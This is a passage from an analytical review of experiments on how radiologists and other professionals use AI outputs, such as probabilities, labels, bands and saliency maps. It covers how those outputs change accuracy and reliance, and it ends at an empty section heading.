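If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 8. The starting odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, so the new odds are 3.43, which is a probability of 77%. The fitted equation predicts a much smaller change:

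(0.26 × 2.08) + (0.88 × −0.85) = −0.20, or 45%

If the AI detected only what the radiologist already saw, its output adds nothing and the correct answer is still 30%. The equation again predicts 45%, because a radiologist who neglects signal dependence treats the two situations alike. The table adds two more cases, one where the evidence partly overlaps and one where the output counts against an opacity given the radiologist's own reading.

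| What the AI's output adds to the radiologist's reading | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of its evidence is new | 8 | 77% | 45% |
| Some of its evidence is new | 2 | 46% | 45% |
| None of its evidence is new | 1 | 30% | 45% |
| It counts against the finding | 0.5 | 18% | 45% |

In the second row, the radiologist overestimates how much of the evidence is new but gives it too little weight, and the two errors almost cancel out.

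The difference between 30% and 45% can change what happens to the patient. From the follow-up recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the median radiologist considered a false positive about half as harmful as a false negative. This implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above about 33%. The radiologist in the example would therefore not recommend it at 30%, before seeing the AI's output, but would at 45%, after seeing it. Recommending follow-up is the right decision in the first two rows of the table and the wrong one in the last two.

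Giving the AI too little weight cannot cause this kind of harm by itself. A radiologist who uses the right likelihood ratio but underweights it adjusts in the right direction, though not far enough, so any resulting change in a decision is an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for d = 1. They estimate d at 0.88, which pulls every answer slightly towards 50%, but most of the harm in the example comes from the overlap.

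Urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. If the radiologist in the example raised b from 0.26 to 1 but still ignored the overlap, their final estimate would be 79%. That is nearly correct when the AI's evidence is new, but 49 percentage points too high when the AI's evidence is what the radiologist has already seen.

### How 35% can push an estimate the wrong way

In the last row of the table, the evidence favours a finding in general but counts against it for a particular radiologist. An uncertain prediction can easily have this effect. Suppose 15% of X-rays show an opacity and the AI reports a calibrated 35%. On its own, this is evidence for an opacity, with a likelihood ratio of about 3, because 35% is more than 15%.

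Now suppose the radiologist has noticed a suspicious patch and thinks the probability is 60%. The AI usually reports a high probability too on X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist. A report of only 35% is therefore a sign that the patch may be harmless, so the radiologist should lower the estimate, but the fitted equation predicts that the radiologist will raise it to 66%.

In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although perfect reasoning would have lowered them. Only the version of the model with signal dependence neglect reproduced this rise, among those Agarwal and colleagues plotted against the data.

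They also divided all the assessments into three groups by comparing the AI's evidence on its own with what it added to the radiologist's reading. The table shows how much the radiologists' distance from the panel's verdict changed when they saw the AI's output, so negative numbers are improvements.

| The AI's evidence on its own, compared with what it added | Share of assessments | Observed change | Change with perfect reasoning | Change predicted by the best-fitting version |
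|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points | −1.8 points |
| Same direction, stronger | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points | +0.1 points |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points | +2.3 points |

Weighted by group size, the observed changes average about +0.2 points, in line with the overall finding of no benefit. The same calculation for perfect reasoning gives an improvement of nearly 8 points, about a third of the average distance, so the radiologists got almost none of the benefit the predictions could have provided.

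The best-fitting version gets the direction right in every row but predicts only a fifth of the improvement in the first row. Radiologists' inconsistency between readings may explain part of the difference. The groups are based on their unaided answers, and an answer that was far off the first time will tend to improve on a second reading even without AI.

When the model gave a finding a very low probability, radiologists lowered their own estimates on average, and AI helped most in these cases. This does not fit a simpler explanation for the harm that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that fear of liability leads radiologists to raise their estimates when the AI's probability is higher than theirs but never to lower them.

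### How firm are the two weights?

The evidence for automation neglect is less secure than the evidence for signal dependence neglect. Radiologists' own probabilities can be poorly calibrated, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after converting the unaided answers to the rates at which the panel found the condition. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted far better than the others. But b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the radiologists were giving the AI's evidence almost the same weight as their own. In the earlier example, a radiologist whose converted probability was 30% would go to 67% with these weights, instead of 45%.

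A low b is also partly reasonable. A radiologist who knows that the AI usually repeats what is visible in the image, but cannot tell when, would be wise to discount all of its output. This caution would count as automation neglect in the equation. Judging how much is new in each case would still be better than applying the same discount to every case, but a displayed probability does not help the radiologist do that, because 35% looks the same whether it comes from the patch the radiologist has noticed or from one the radiologist has missed.

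The displayed probabilities may also have contributed to the problem. In Design 1, the AI's average prediction was about 31%, while the panel found an airspace opacity in about 16% of cases and a cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13%. If the average covers these two findings, the displayed probabilities were roughly twice as high as they should have been by the panel's standard. A radiologist who took a displayed 35% at face value would then have raised their own estimate too far, even with flawless reasoning.

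This would not directly distort the likelihood ratios in the equation, because Agarwal and colleagues calculated them from the panel's verdicts rather than from the displayed numbers. But it does affect how we should interpret the radiologists' behaviour. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI's predictions work. Recalibrating the display would address only the second possibility.

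### Who gained from the AI

About 48% of the radiologists did better with AI on the two main findings. If a hospital could predict which radiologists would benefit, it could show the probabilities only to them.

Feiyang Yu and colleagues looked for such predictors in 2024, using data from 140 of the radiologists. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain from AI. Accuracy without AI did not predict it either, which is more surprising, since weaker radiologists have more room to improve.

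Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill on one set of cases and their improvement with AI on another. Had they used the same cases for both, a radiologist who did unusually badly without AI by chance would have looked weak and would also have seemed to improve with AI, because the bad luck was unlikely to recur. When they deliberately ran the analysis this way, they found a strong but false relationship in which weaker radiologists gained more.

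The accuracy of the AI's prediction was a better guide to whether seeing it helped radiologists than anything about the radiologists themselves. When the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average probability, radiologists who saw it improved by about 0.7 points. In the few cases where it was wrong by more than 80 points, they got worse by about 17 points, even though they underweighted the AI.

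Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with all 227 radiologists, testing whether the findings of an earlier experiment also hold for them. In that experiment, which Martin co-authored, members of the public judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants with lower accuracy gained more from AI. Among participants with the same accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more.

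The analysis converts each probability into a yes-or-no answer, using 50% as the cutoff, and counts how often that answer matches the panel's. A radiologist's confidence is the probability given to the chosen answer, so someone who reports 20% is 80% confident that the finding is absent. The gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers shows how well calibrated the radiologist is.

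Both patterns reappeared. Radiologists gained about 0.7 percentage points more from AI if their unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower than that of others with similar gaps, and about 0.5 points more if their gap was one standard deviation smaller than that of others with similar accuracy. The relationship between accuracy alone and the gain from AI narrowly missed statistical significance, which helps explain why Yu and colleagues found no reliable relationship.

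There is only weak evidence that people who know how often they are wrong are better at deciding when to take advice, though the idea is plausible. Neither association was statistically significant in the 140-radiologist subsample. The association for confidence also lost significance when Martin replaced the overall gap with a version of the expected calibration error. Both associations are small compared with the variation in individual results, which had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. They do not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would make AI more useful to them.

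Martin also reports that average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points. This is consistent with the main analysis, which found no average improvement, because the two measures differ. Martin's covers 15 findings instead of two, and it changes only when a radiologist's probability crosses 50%. If a radiologist moves from 30% to 45% on an X-ray without the finding, the error grows by 15 points in Agarwal and colleagues' measure, but Martin's figure stays the same.

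### What the panel can and cannot settle

All these results measure agreement with a panel of five experts rather than with a definitive diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues had little choice, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients whose scans already look suspicious. A panel can give a verdict on every patient. But if an AI prediction correctly contradicted all five experts, it would count as an error, and so would the answer of a radiologist who followed it.

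The AI's measured performance depends considerably on which experts set the reference standard. When the researchers replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the average answer of the other participants who had read the case with its clinical history but without AI, the model fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to the 43rd, even though the two standards agreed in 88.9% of cases.

The average effect of showing the predictions also depends on the standard used to measure error. AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.6 points when the standard was the panel's average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It increased the error by 1.9 points when the standard was the answers of participants who had seen only the X-ray. This second standard may be unfair to the AI, because a radiologist whose estimate moves towards the AI's will often move away from those of unaided radiologists. The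 average benefit isn't large under any of the alternative standards, and uncertain predictions do harm under most of them.

The radiologists read past cases with no consequences for patients, and they used the AI only briefly. A radiologist who worked with the same model for a year and learned how its cases turned out might learn to recognize when its probability reflected only what was already obvious. The results also come from one model and mainly two findings, and they could differ for a condition such as pneumothorax, where the model had less of an advantage.

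Agarwal and colleagues used the same data to calculate which cases should go to the AI alone or to an unaided radiologist, but the data cannot show which kind of output a radiologist should see. Every radiologist who received AI predictions received probabilities, so the experiment did not test labels or saliency maps. A label would still have overlapped with the radiologist's own evidence, because the model would have computed it from the same image. With a threshold of 50%, the label for the 35% prediction would have been negative. This might have kept some radiologists from raising their own estimates in response to an uncertain prediction, and led others to dismiss a finding that was there. A saliency map might have helped a radiologist recognize that the model was reacting to a patch the radiologist had already considered.

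## Whether radiologists decide better with a probability than with a label

Very few experiments have shown radiologists the same AI finding with and without a number. *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces on lung nodule and mass* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) came closest to a direct comparison, and the display without a number did best.

Eight radiologists and two trainees looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays. Tissue tests had confirmed nodules in 81 patients, and CT had confirmed that the other 59 were normal. Tang and colleagues fitted commercial AI software from Annalise.ai with three displays. The readers saw either one of these displays or no AI output, with four weeks between sessions. The P-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the display had no effect.

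| Display | Readers' AUC | Change from no AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | | |
| Text | 0.87 | +0.05 | Below 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.66 |

Tang and colleagues tested each display only against no AI, so the 0.10 difference in AUC between the second and third rows is not a tested effect of the confidence score. The gain without the score and the loss with it were both 0.05, but their P-values are far apart, so the results with the score must have been much less consistent. Working back from the P-value of 0.46 gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.08 for the effect of text with a score, which is compatible with anything from serious harm to a useful benefit.

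The mix of cases may also have made the score less useful. Nodules appeared on 58% of the X-rays, far more than in ordinary practice, so a score calibrated for an ordinary hospital would have been too low for this set.

Eight of the ten readers preferred the display with all three elements, although readers performed no better with it than without AI. Radiologists' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which display helps them.

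### What a confidence figure means

"Confidence" has no standard meaning on a radiologist's screen. With a threshold of 50%, the earlier example of "pneumothorax: 35%" could also appear as "no pneumothorax: 65%" in software that shows the probability of the class it chose.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment on joint X-rays that calculated confidence with another formula, |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability. The result is 0% when p is 50%, and 100% when p is 0% or 100%. The example would appear as "no pneumothorax: 30%". A radiologist who read 30% as the chance that the label was right would think the software was probably wrong, although the model's probability for that label was 65%. Experiments on "confidence" can therefore produce different results partly because they tested different numbers.

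### Certainty displayed with breast images

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) showed radiologists the probability of the class the AI had chosen. Four radiologists used cropped mammograms to judge whether 200 breast lesions were benign or malignant. All the lesions were in BI-RADS category 4, and biopsies had found cancer in 99 of them. The AI had an AUC of 0.80. Its sensitivity was 76% and its specificity was 70%, so its labels were right about 73% of the time.

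In a study by Jungmann and colleagues, radiologists were right 75.0% of the time on their own, 75.3% after seeing a heat map, and 77.8% after also seeing the AI's label and its certainty. The study reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.0 percentage points for the 2.8-point improvement over unaided reading. That interval is probably too narrow, because the reported P-value of 0.045 would normally go with an interval that nearly reaches zero.

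The AI was slightly less accurate than the radiologists, so they could not have improved by always copying its answers. They changed only 5.3% of their answers, and 64% of those changes were correct. The certainty figure may have helped them choose when to follow the AI, and all four said it affected their trust. A certainty of 70% to 80% with a plausible heat map made them reconsider. But the label and the certainty appeared together, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the label alone would have worked as well.

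In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 American clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was right 81% of the time. Each clinician first read ten images unaided, then ten with the AI's label, then ten with a probability for each class, and finally two more sets with the suspected tumour marked. Because everyone followed the same order, practice or tiredness could explain any difference between the label and the probabilities.

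The study's more useful finding is that high confidence scores raised clinicians' trust but also led to over-reliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. When the scores were low, clinicians agreed with the AI less and took longer. The software may have encouraged over-reliance, because it asked clinicians for their own diagnosis only if they rated their agreement with the AI below 3 out of 5.

### A label without a number

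In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much radiologists gain from a label without a probability. Eight radiologists read 75 prostate MRI scans, 23 of them from patients with biopsy-confirmed, clinically significant cancer. After making a diagnosis, they saw the AI's yes-or-no answer, with an outline of any suspected lesion, and could change their diagnosis.

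| First round, 75 scans | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0.674 | 0.627 to 0.719 |
| Radiologists with the AI's label | 0.701 | 0.656 to 0.746 |
| AI's label alone | 0.730 | 0.686 to 0.772 |

The label helped a little, with a one-sided P-value of 0.033. The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 scans and changed their answer on fewer than 5 of those. In a second round, they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis, along with figures on their own and the AI's earlier performance. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists' AUC with AI was 0.711 in the first round and 0.708 in the second, so the changes did not make them more accurate.

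The radiologists had some reason to be cautious. In the first round, only half of the AI's positive labels were correct, and the display did not distinguish strong positives from marginal ones. Chen and colleagues did not test showing a probability, which might have helped the radiologists decide which labels to follow but might also have given them more excuses to keep their first answer.

The results also suggest that radiologists and AI can complement each other. In the first round, a majority vote of the eight radiologists, each using the AI, had an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.730 for the AI alone. In the second round, the vote did not beat the AI.

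### Advice from language models

Language models can give a diagnosis, a statement of confidence and written reasons. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of such advice, published by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in August 2026. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases with X-rays or other scans. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

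Readers used the advice well more often when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82, P = 0.003). This does not show that displaying confidence helped, because a model tends to be right more often when it is confident, and accepting correct advice is easier than spotting an error. To measure the effect of the display, researchers would have to give all readers the same advice but show only some of them the confidence.

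Better written reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong diagnosis of synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, that came with a persuasive explanation.

Listing alternatives does not necessarily protect against error either. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a randomized experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments, either without AI or with a language model's answer presented as a single diagnosis, a differential diagnosis (a list of possibilities) or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists performed best with step-by-step reasoning, while the differential diagnosis made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Like a set of probabilities, a differential diagnosis is meant to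 show possibilities that a single label hides, though the two are not equivalent.

### Older evidence from skin lesions

The most favourable result for probabilities comes from dermatology. In 2020 Philipp Tschandl and colleagues asked 302 readers to choose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions. When readers saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither a single probability of malignancy nor a set of similar images with known diagnoses brought such an improvement.

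The difference probably arose because a probability of malignancy does not help much in choosing among several benign conditions. The experiment is good evidence for showing doctors all the class probabilities instead of one summary figure when they have to name the disease. But no group saw only the AI's top diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show that the probabilities themselves were necessary.

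### How less detail can improve a decision

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) shows mathematically that less detail can help people who misjudge the AI's evidence, as radiologists tend to. It cannot help someone who reasons perfectly. The method divides the AI's probabilities into a few bands and shows the user only which band a case falls in. With two bands, the result is a label with a threshold chosen to suit the decision.

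Suppose an AI gives calibrated probabilities for 400 X-rays, half of which show a finding. A false positive is as harmful as a false negative, so the radiologist should report the finding when its probability is above 50%. The radiologist's own estimate is 40% for every X-ray and adds no information to the AI's probability. When shown that probability, the radiologist adds only half of its log-odds to their own. In the two-band version, the radiologist learns only whether the AI's probability is above or below 50%, and knows that 75% of X-rays in the upper band and 25% in the lower band show the finding.

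| AI's probability | X-rays | With the finding | Radiologist's estimate after seeing the probability | Radiologist's estimate after seeing the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 18% | 28% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 35% | 28% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 45% | 54% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 67% | 54% |

The decisions differ only in the 60% row. With the full probability, the radiologist's estimate stays below 50%, so they call all 100 of those X-rays negative and miss 60 findings. With the band, they call all 100 positive and are wrong about 40. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, which is as good as following the AI every time. The band groups the marginal cases with the clear ones, which makes the evidence in the marginal cases look stronger and offsets the radiologist's tendency to underweight it.

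Bands help only if radiologists are willing to act on them. The same bands would harm a more sceptical radiologist whose own estimate was 30%. The upper band would raise that estimate only to 43%, so this radiologist would call every X-ray negative and be right half the time. With the full probability, the estimate for the 90% cases would rise to 56%, and overall accuracy would be 70%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows a biased user's own opinion of a case, some two-band display always works better than the full probability. Designers rarely know this in practice, but Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the threshold at which someone with only the AI's output would act is a good approximation to the best one. The approximation works best when small changes to the threshold don't affect who follows the message, and when the people who follow it have typical cases. This threshold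 would be 50% in the example, but about 33% for a follow-up recommendation if a false positive does half as much harm as a false negative.

### Two bands for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the theory on 149 American loan specialists, who approved or denied real applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision. The AI had an AUC of 0.79. It had every detail the specialists saw, and their judgement added no useful information to its prediction. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions.

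Participants were right about 69.8% of the time with the full probability, 67.8% without AI, and 73.8% with two bands divided at 50%. The bands' advantage over the full probability was 4.0 percentage points, and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 7.3. Adjusting for differences between applications reduced the advantage to 2.9 points, with an interval of about 0.2 to 5.6. The bands also saved about three seconds per decision.

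Moving the threshold removed the benefit. Accuracy was 68.8% with a threshold of 30% and 66.6% with a threshold of 70%, both close to the result without AI. In radiology, a vendor's label may use a threshold that does not suit the hospital's decision. If such a label did not help radiologists, that would not show that labels in general are worse than probabilities.

When the specialists could choose their own display, 69 chose the full probability, 45 chose two bands and 35 chose no AI. About half of those who had done best with two bands still chose the probability. This fits the mismatch between preference and performance that Tang and colleagues found.

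### Three bands for fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such advantage for bands. They asked members of the American public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing the AI's full probability. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing a probability of x. Accuracy was about 73% when the AI's probability was 24%, and about 79% when it was 81%. If the software merged equal numbers of these cases and displayed their average, about 53%, the estimated accuracy would be only about 63%. A curve with this shape is called convex. When V is convex, merging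 cases and showing their average probability never improves accuracy, so showing the full probability is at least as good as showing any set of bands.

However, the curve was close to three straight lines, so bands that matched those lines would lose little. The best three bands had boundaries at 40% and 68%. In the second stage, new participants saw each band's average probability (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour or a phrase. They were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 72.3% with the full probability and 68.9% without the AI's assessment. The 0.2-point difference between the bands and the full probability had a P-value of 0.724, which implies a margin of error of about one point either way.

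Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also tested an arrangement in which the AI decided alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. People decided the uncertain cases in between after seeing the AI's full probability, and overall accuracy was 74.9%. A similar arrangement that hid the probability in uncertain cases reached 74.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their analysis supports full disclosure in uncertain cases, but the measured benefit was close to zero.

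### Why the two experiments disagree

The next table compares the main results. "AI alone" is the accuracy people would have achieved by always following the AI.

| Display | Dreyfuss and Hoong, loan specialists | Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 67.8% | 68.9% |
| Full probability | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Best bands tested | 73.8% (two bands) | 72.5% (three bands) |
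| AI alone | 82% | 73.3% |

Loan specialists who saw the full probability were 12 points less accurate than the AI, while fact-checkers were only 1 point less accurate. Bands therefore had much more potential to help the loan specialists, who would have done best by following the AI every time. Fact-checkers often knew or could find things the AI did not, so pushing them to follow it would have made them ignore useful information.

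Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's calculations support this explanation. When they changed the goal from getting correct answers to getting people to follow the AI, the best design became a two-part signal like Dreyfuss and Hoong's. So the choice between a label and a probability depends partly on whether the person should usually defer to the AI.

Radiologists fall somewhere between the two groups, because the 227 in the chest X-ray experiment added information that the AI lacked but used its predictions poorly. Bands might help radiologists make better use of the predictions, but could also lead them to follow the AI when their own reading was better.

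### What may not carry over to radiologists

The convex curve from the fact-checking experiment may not apply to X-rays. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the average probability behind a message. That assumption is reasonable when the person and the AI have largely separate evidence. In the experiment, the fact-checkers' judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

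A radiologist and an AI look at the same image, so their evidence overlaps. Suppose the AI gives every X-ray in one group a 50% probability of disease because they are hard to read, and in another group gives half the X-rays 0% and half 100%. The average is 50% in both groups, but the radiologist will probably find the second group easier, because whatever made the AI certain is often visible to a person too. Researchers would have to measure radiologists' accuracy with each kind of group, because they could not reliably predict it from their accuracy at single probabilities.

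The fact-checkers and the radiologists may also have neglected the AI for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave its probability about the right weight but trusted their own evidence too much. The 227 radiologists seemed to give the AI's evidence too little weight, although that finding was less certain.

Both experiments also gave the same reward for every correct answer and treated both kinds of error alike. In radiology, a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a display that raised overall accuracy by reducing false alarms could still be worse for patients if it led to more missed cancers.

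### Choosing a display on this evidence

The main evidence for a plain label in radiology comes from Tang and colleagues' text display, with weaker support from the small gain in the prostate study. Both show that radiologists can benefit from an AI finding without a number, but not that adding a number would remove the benefit.

A radiologist needs a probability to calculate a patient's risk or to apply a threshold that suits the patient, but none of the radiology experiments reviewed here shows that adding probabilities to labels improves decisions by itself. The 227 radiologists who saw only probabilities became no more accurate on average. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its radiologists will decide better if it puts a percentage next to every finding.

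Bands are the least tested option, since neither experiment on them involved radiologists. They are most promising where the AI is clearly more accurate than the radiologist and the hospital knows the harms of each kind of error and can set the threshold to reflect them. A third band for uncertain cases might prevent the errors that middling probabilities caused among the 227 radiologists, but it could also hide useful differences between those cases.

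A direct test would have the same radiologists read cases with no AI output, with a label, with bands and with a calibrated probability, in random order and with all outputs from one model. It would check their decisions against a reference standard such as biopsy and weigh missed disease against false alarms. It would need many more than ten readers, because Tang and colleagues' results are consistent with a confidence score doing either considerable harm or some good. Until such a test is done, a sensible display would show a label whose threshold suits the decision and let radiologists open the probability when they need it, although nobody has compared that display with the alternatives.

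## Whether adding a saliency map improves the decision

A saliency map could improve a radiologist's decision in two ways. A patch of colour over the top of the left lung may lead the radiologist to a small pneumothorax they had overlooked. A patch over a chest drain may give them a reason to reject a false finding of pneumothorax. People who recommend maps as a safeguard rely mainly on the second effect. They expect radiologists to catch the model's errors by seeing which regions influenced it.

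Average accuracy cannot show whether this happens. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI's advice is right, G the change in readers' accuracy on those cases when they also see a map, and L the change on the remaining cases. The overall change is:

a × G + (1 − a) × L

Suppose a map only makes readers agree with the AI more often, raising their accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right (G = +2) and lowering it by 10 points when the AI is wrong (L = −10). If the AI is right 90% of the time, average accuracy would rise by 0.8 points, even though readers would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

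### Arrows on advice that was always right

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested only correct advice. They gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a diagnosis. Of the physicians, 106 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Half of the X-rays, chosen at random, had arrows pointing to the area on which the diagnosis was based. A senior radiologist had prepared the advice and the arrows.

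On the six cases in the analysis, the arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (P = 0.042). Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.12), but they were already right about nine times in ten. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

The physicians answered by agreeing or disagreeing with the advice. Agreeing was always correct, so anything that made them more willing to agree would have raised their measured accuracy. Gaube and colleagues also told about half of them that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was the same, but physicians who thought it came from an AI were right more often (P = 0.007). That belief could not have helped them see a fracture, so it probably just made them more willing to agree. The arrows may have worked partly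 in the same way.

### Boxes compared with example images

In 2022 researchers at Johns Hopkins University ran an experiment in which some of the AI advice was wrong. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of them were still in residency. Each participant examined eight chest X-rays with a short clinical history, then saw advice from an AI tool called ChestAId, which they could accept, modify or reject.

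ChestAId was fictitious, and radiologists had prepared its advice and explanations. Each physician received correct advice on six randomly chosen cases and incorrect advice on the other two. The cases came from the same earlier study that Gaube and colleagues used, so the two experiments are not fully independent, even though different physicians took part.

The researchers assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation was a box around the part of the X-ray said to have informed the advice. A global explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, shown for comparison. The table gives the results for all physicians combined.

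| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 541 of 583 | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Example image | 617 of 723 | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box | 45 of 191 | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Example image | 62 of 238 | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw example images (P < 0.001). When it was wrong, they were 2.5 points less accurate, but that estimate comes from only 429 readings and has a margin of error of about 8 points. With three pieces of right advice for every wrong one, physicians who saw boxes were 5 points more accurate overall.

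The difference between showing a box and showing an example image varied by case. When the advice correctly identified a rib fracture, 64% of physicians who saw a box made the diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw an example image. When ChestAId falsely reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 21% of those with a box gave the right answer, compared with 39% of those with an example image. But when it reported a lung nodule instead of the rib fracture, 22% of those with a box gave the right answer, compared with 6.5% of those with an example image.

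Every physician saw the advice with an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether a box is better than no explanation. The physicians also gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some of those who gave a wrong diagnosis after incorrect advice might have done so without it.

### Quick agreement

The researchers suspected that boxes worked partly by making physicians agree faster. They defined "simple trust" as how far a physician's diagnosis moved towards or away from the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. Quick agreement gives a large positive value, quick disagreement gives a large negative one, and a slow decision of either kind gives a value near zero.

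Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images by 1.32 percentage points of agreement per second (adjusted P = 0.048). The difference was nearly the same when the advice was right (1.37) and when it was wrong (1.32). The researchers describe this as reliance without verification, but the measure cannot show that physicians skipped checking the advice. They may have checked it faster because a box shows them where to look. But there is no sign that they rejected more of the wrong advice, as they should have if boxes had made checking more effective.

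ChestAId also displayed a randomly chosen confidence between 65% and 94%, so a high figure was no evidence that the advice was right. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the displayed confidence was below 80%, and the other physicians did so only if it was 80% or above. The displayed confidence may not fully explain these results, because the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical example images when the confidence was high.

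### Real maps, written reasons and both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used explanations from a working model and included cases without explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly trained in chest X-rays but not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map added, 20 with a written explanation added, and 20 with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

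Three experienced radiologists decided whether each piece of advice was right and rated from 1 to 7 how much of each explanation was clinically correct. The researchers then selected cases so that the advice was right in 70% of them and the ratings covered the whole scale.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The model had learned to write from radiologists' reports and used the same kind of language about location, severity and certainty, which may have made its mistakes more persuasive.

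The quality of the explanation also mattered. When the model wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, its poor explanations helped participants reject the suggestion. When it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, its explanations were highly rated and led participants to accept the error. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, as with a bulla mistaken for a pneumothorax.

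Poor explanations also reduced accuracy when the model's advice was correct. When the model correctly identified aspiration, in which food or fluid enters the lungs, participants who saw its poor explanations were less accurate than those who saw the advice alone.

Kayser and colleagues therefore separated cases in which the explanation matched the advice (a good explanation with right advice, or a poor one with wrong advice) from cases in which it did not. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with advice alone. The matched figures for the map and the text come from subtracting the differences the paper reports.

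| Added to the advice | Explanation matched the advice | Explanation did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Map | +1.8 points | −4.9 points |
| Written explanation | −0.8 points | No clear effect |
| Both | +6.3 points | −3.9 points |

The gain of 6.3 points is the most reliable result in the table, because a gain from showing both remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The loss of 3.9 points narrowly missed significance even without that correction. Kayser and colleagues also give the gain as 4.3 points in one place. If that figure is right, the map alone did not help even in matched cases.

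A hospital cannot show only matching explanations, because it would first have to know whether the advice was right. Based on the table's figures, a map alone would improve overall accuracy only if its quality matched the advice in more than about 73% of cases, and a map with text only if it did so in more than about 38%. How often explanations and advice match in practice is unknown, because the researchers chose their cases to include explanations of every quality.

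### What clinicians prefer

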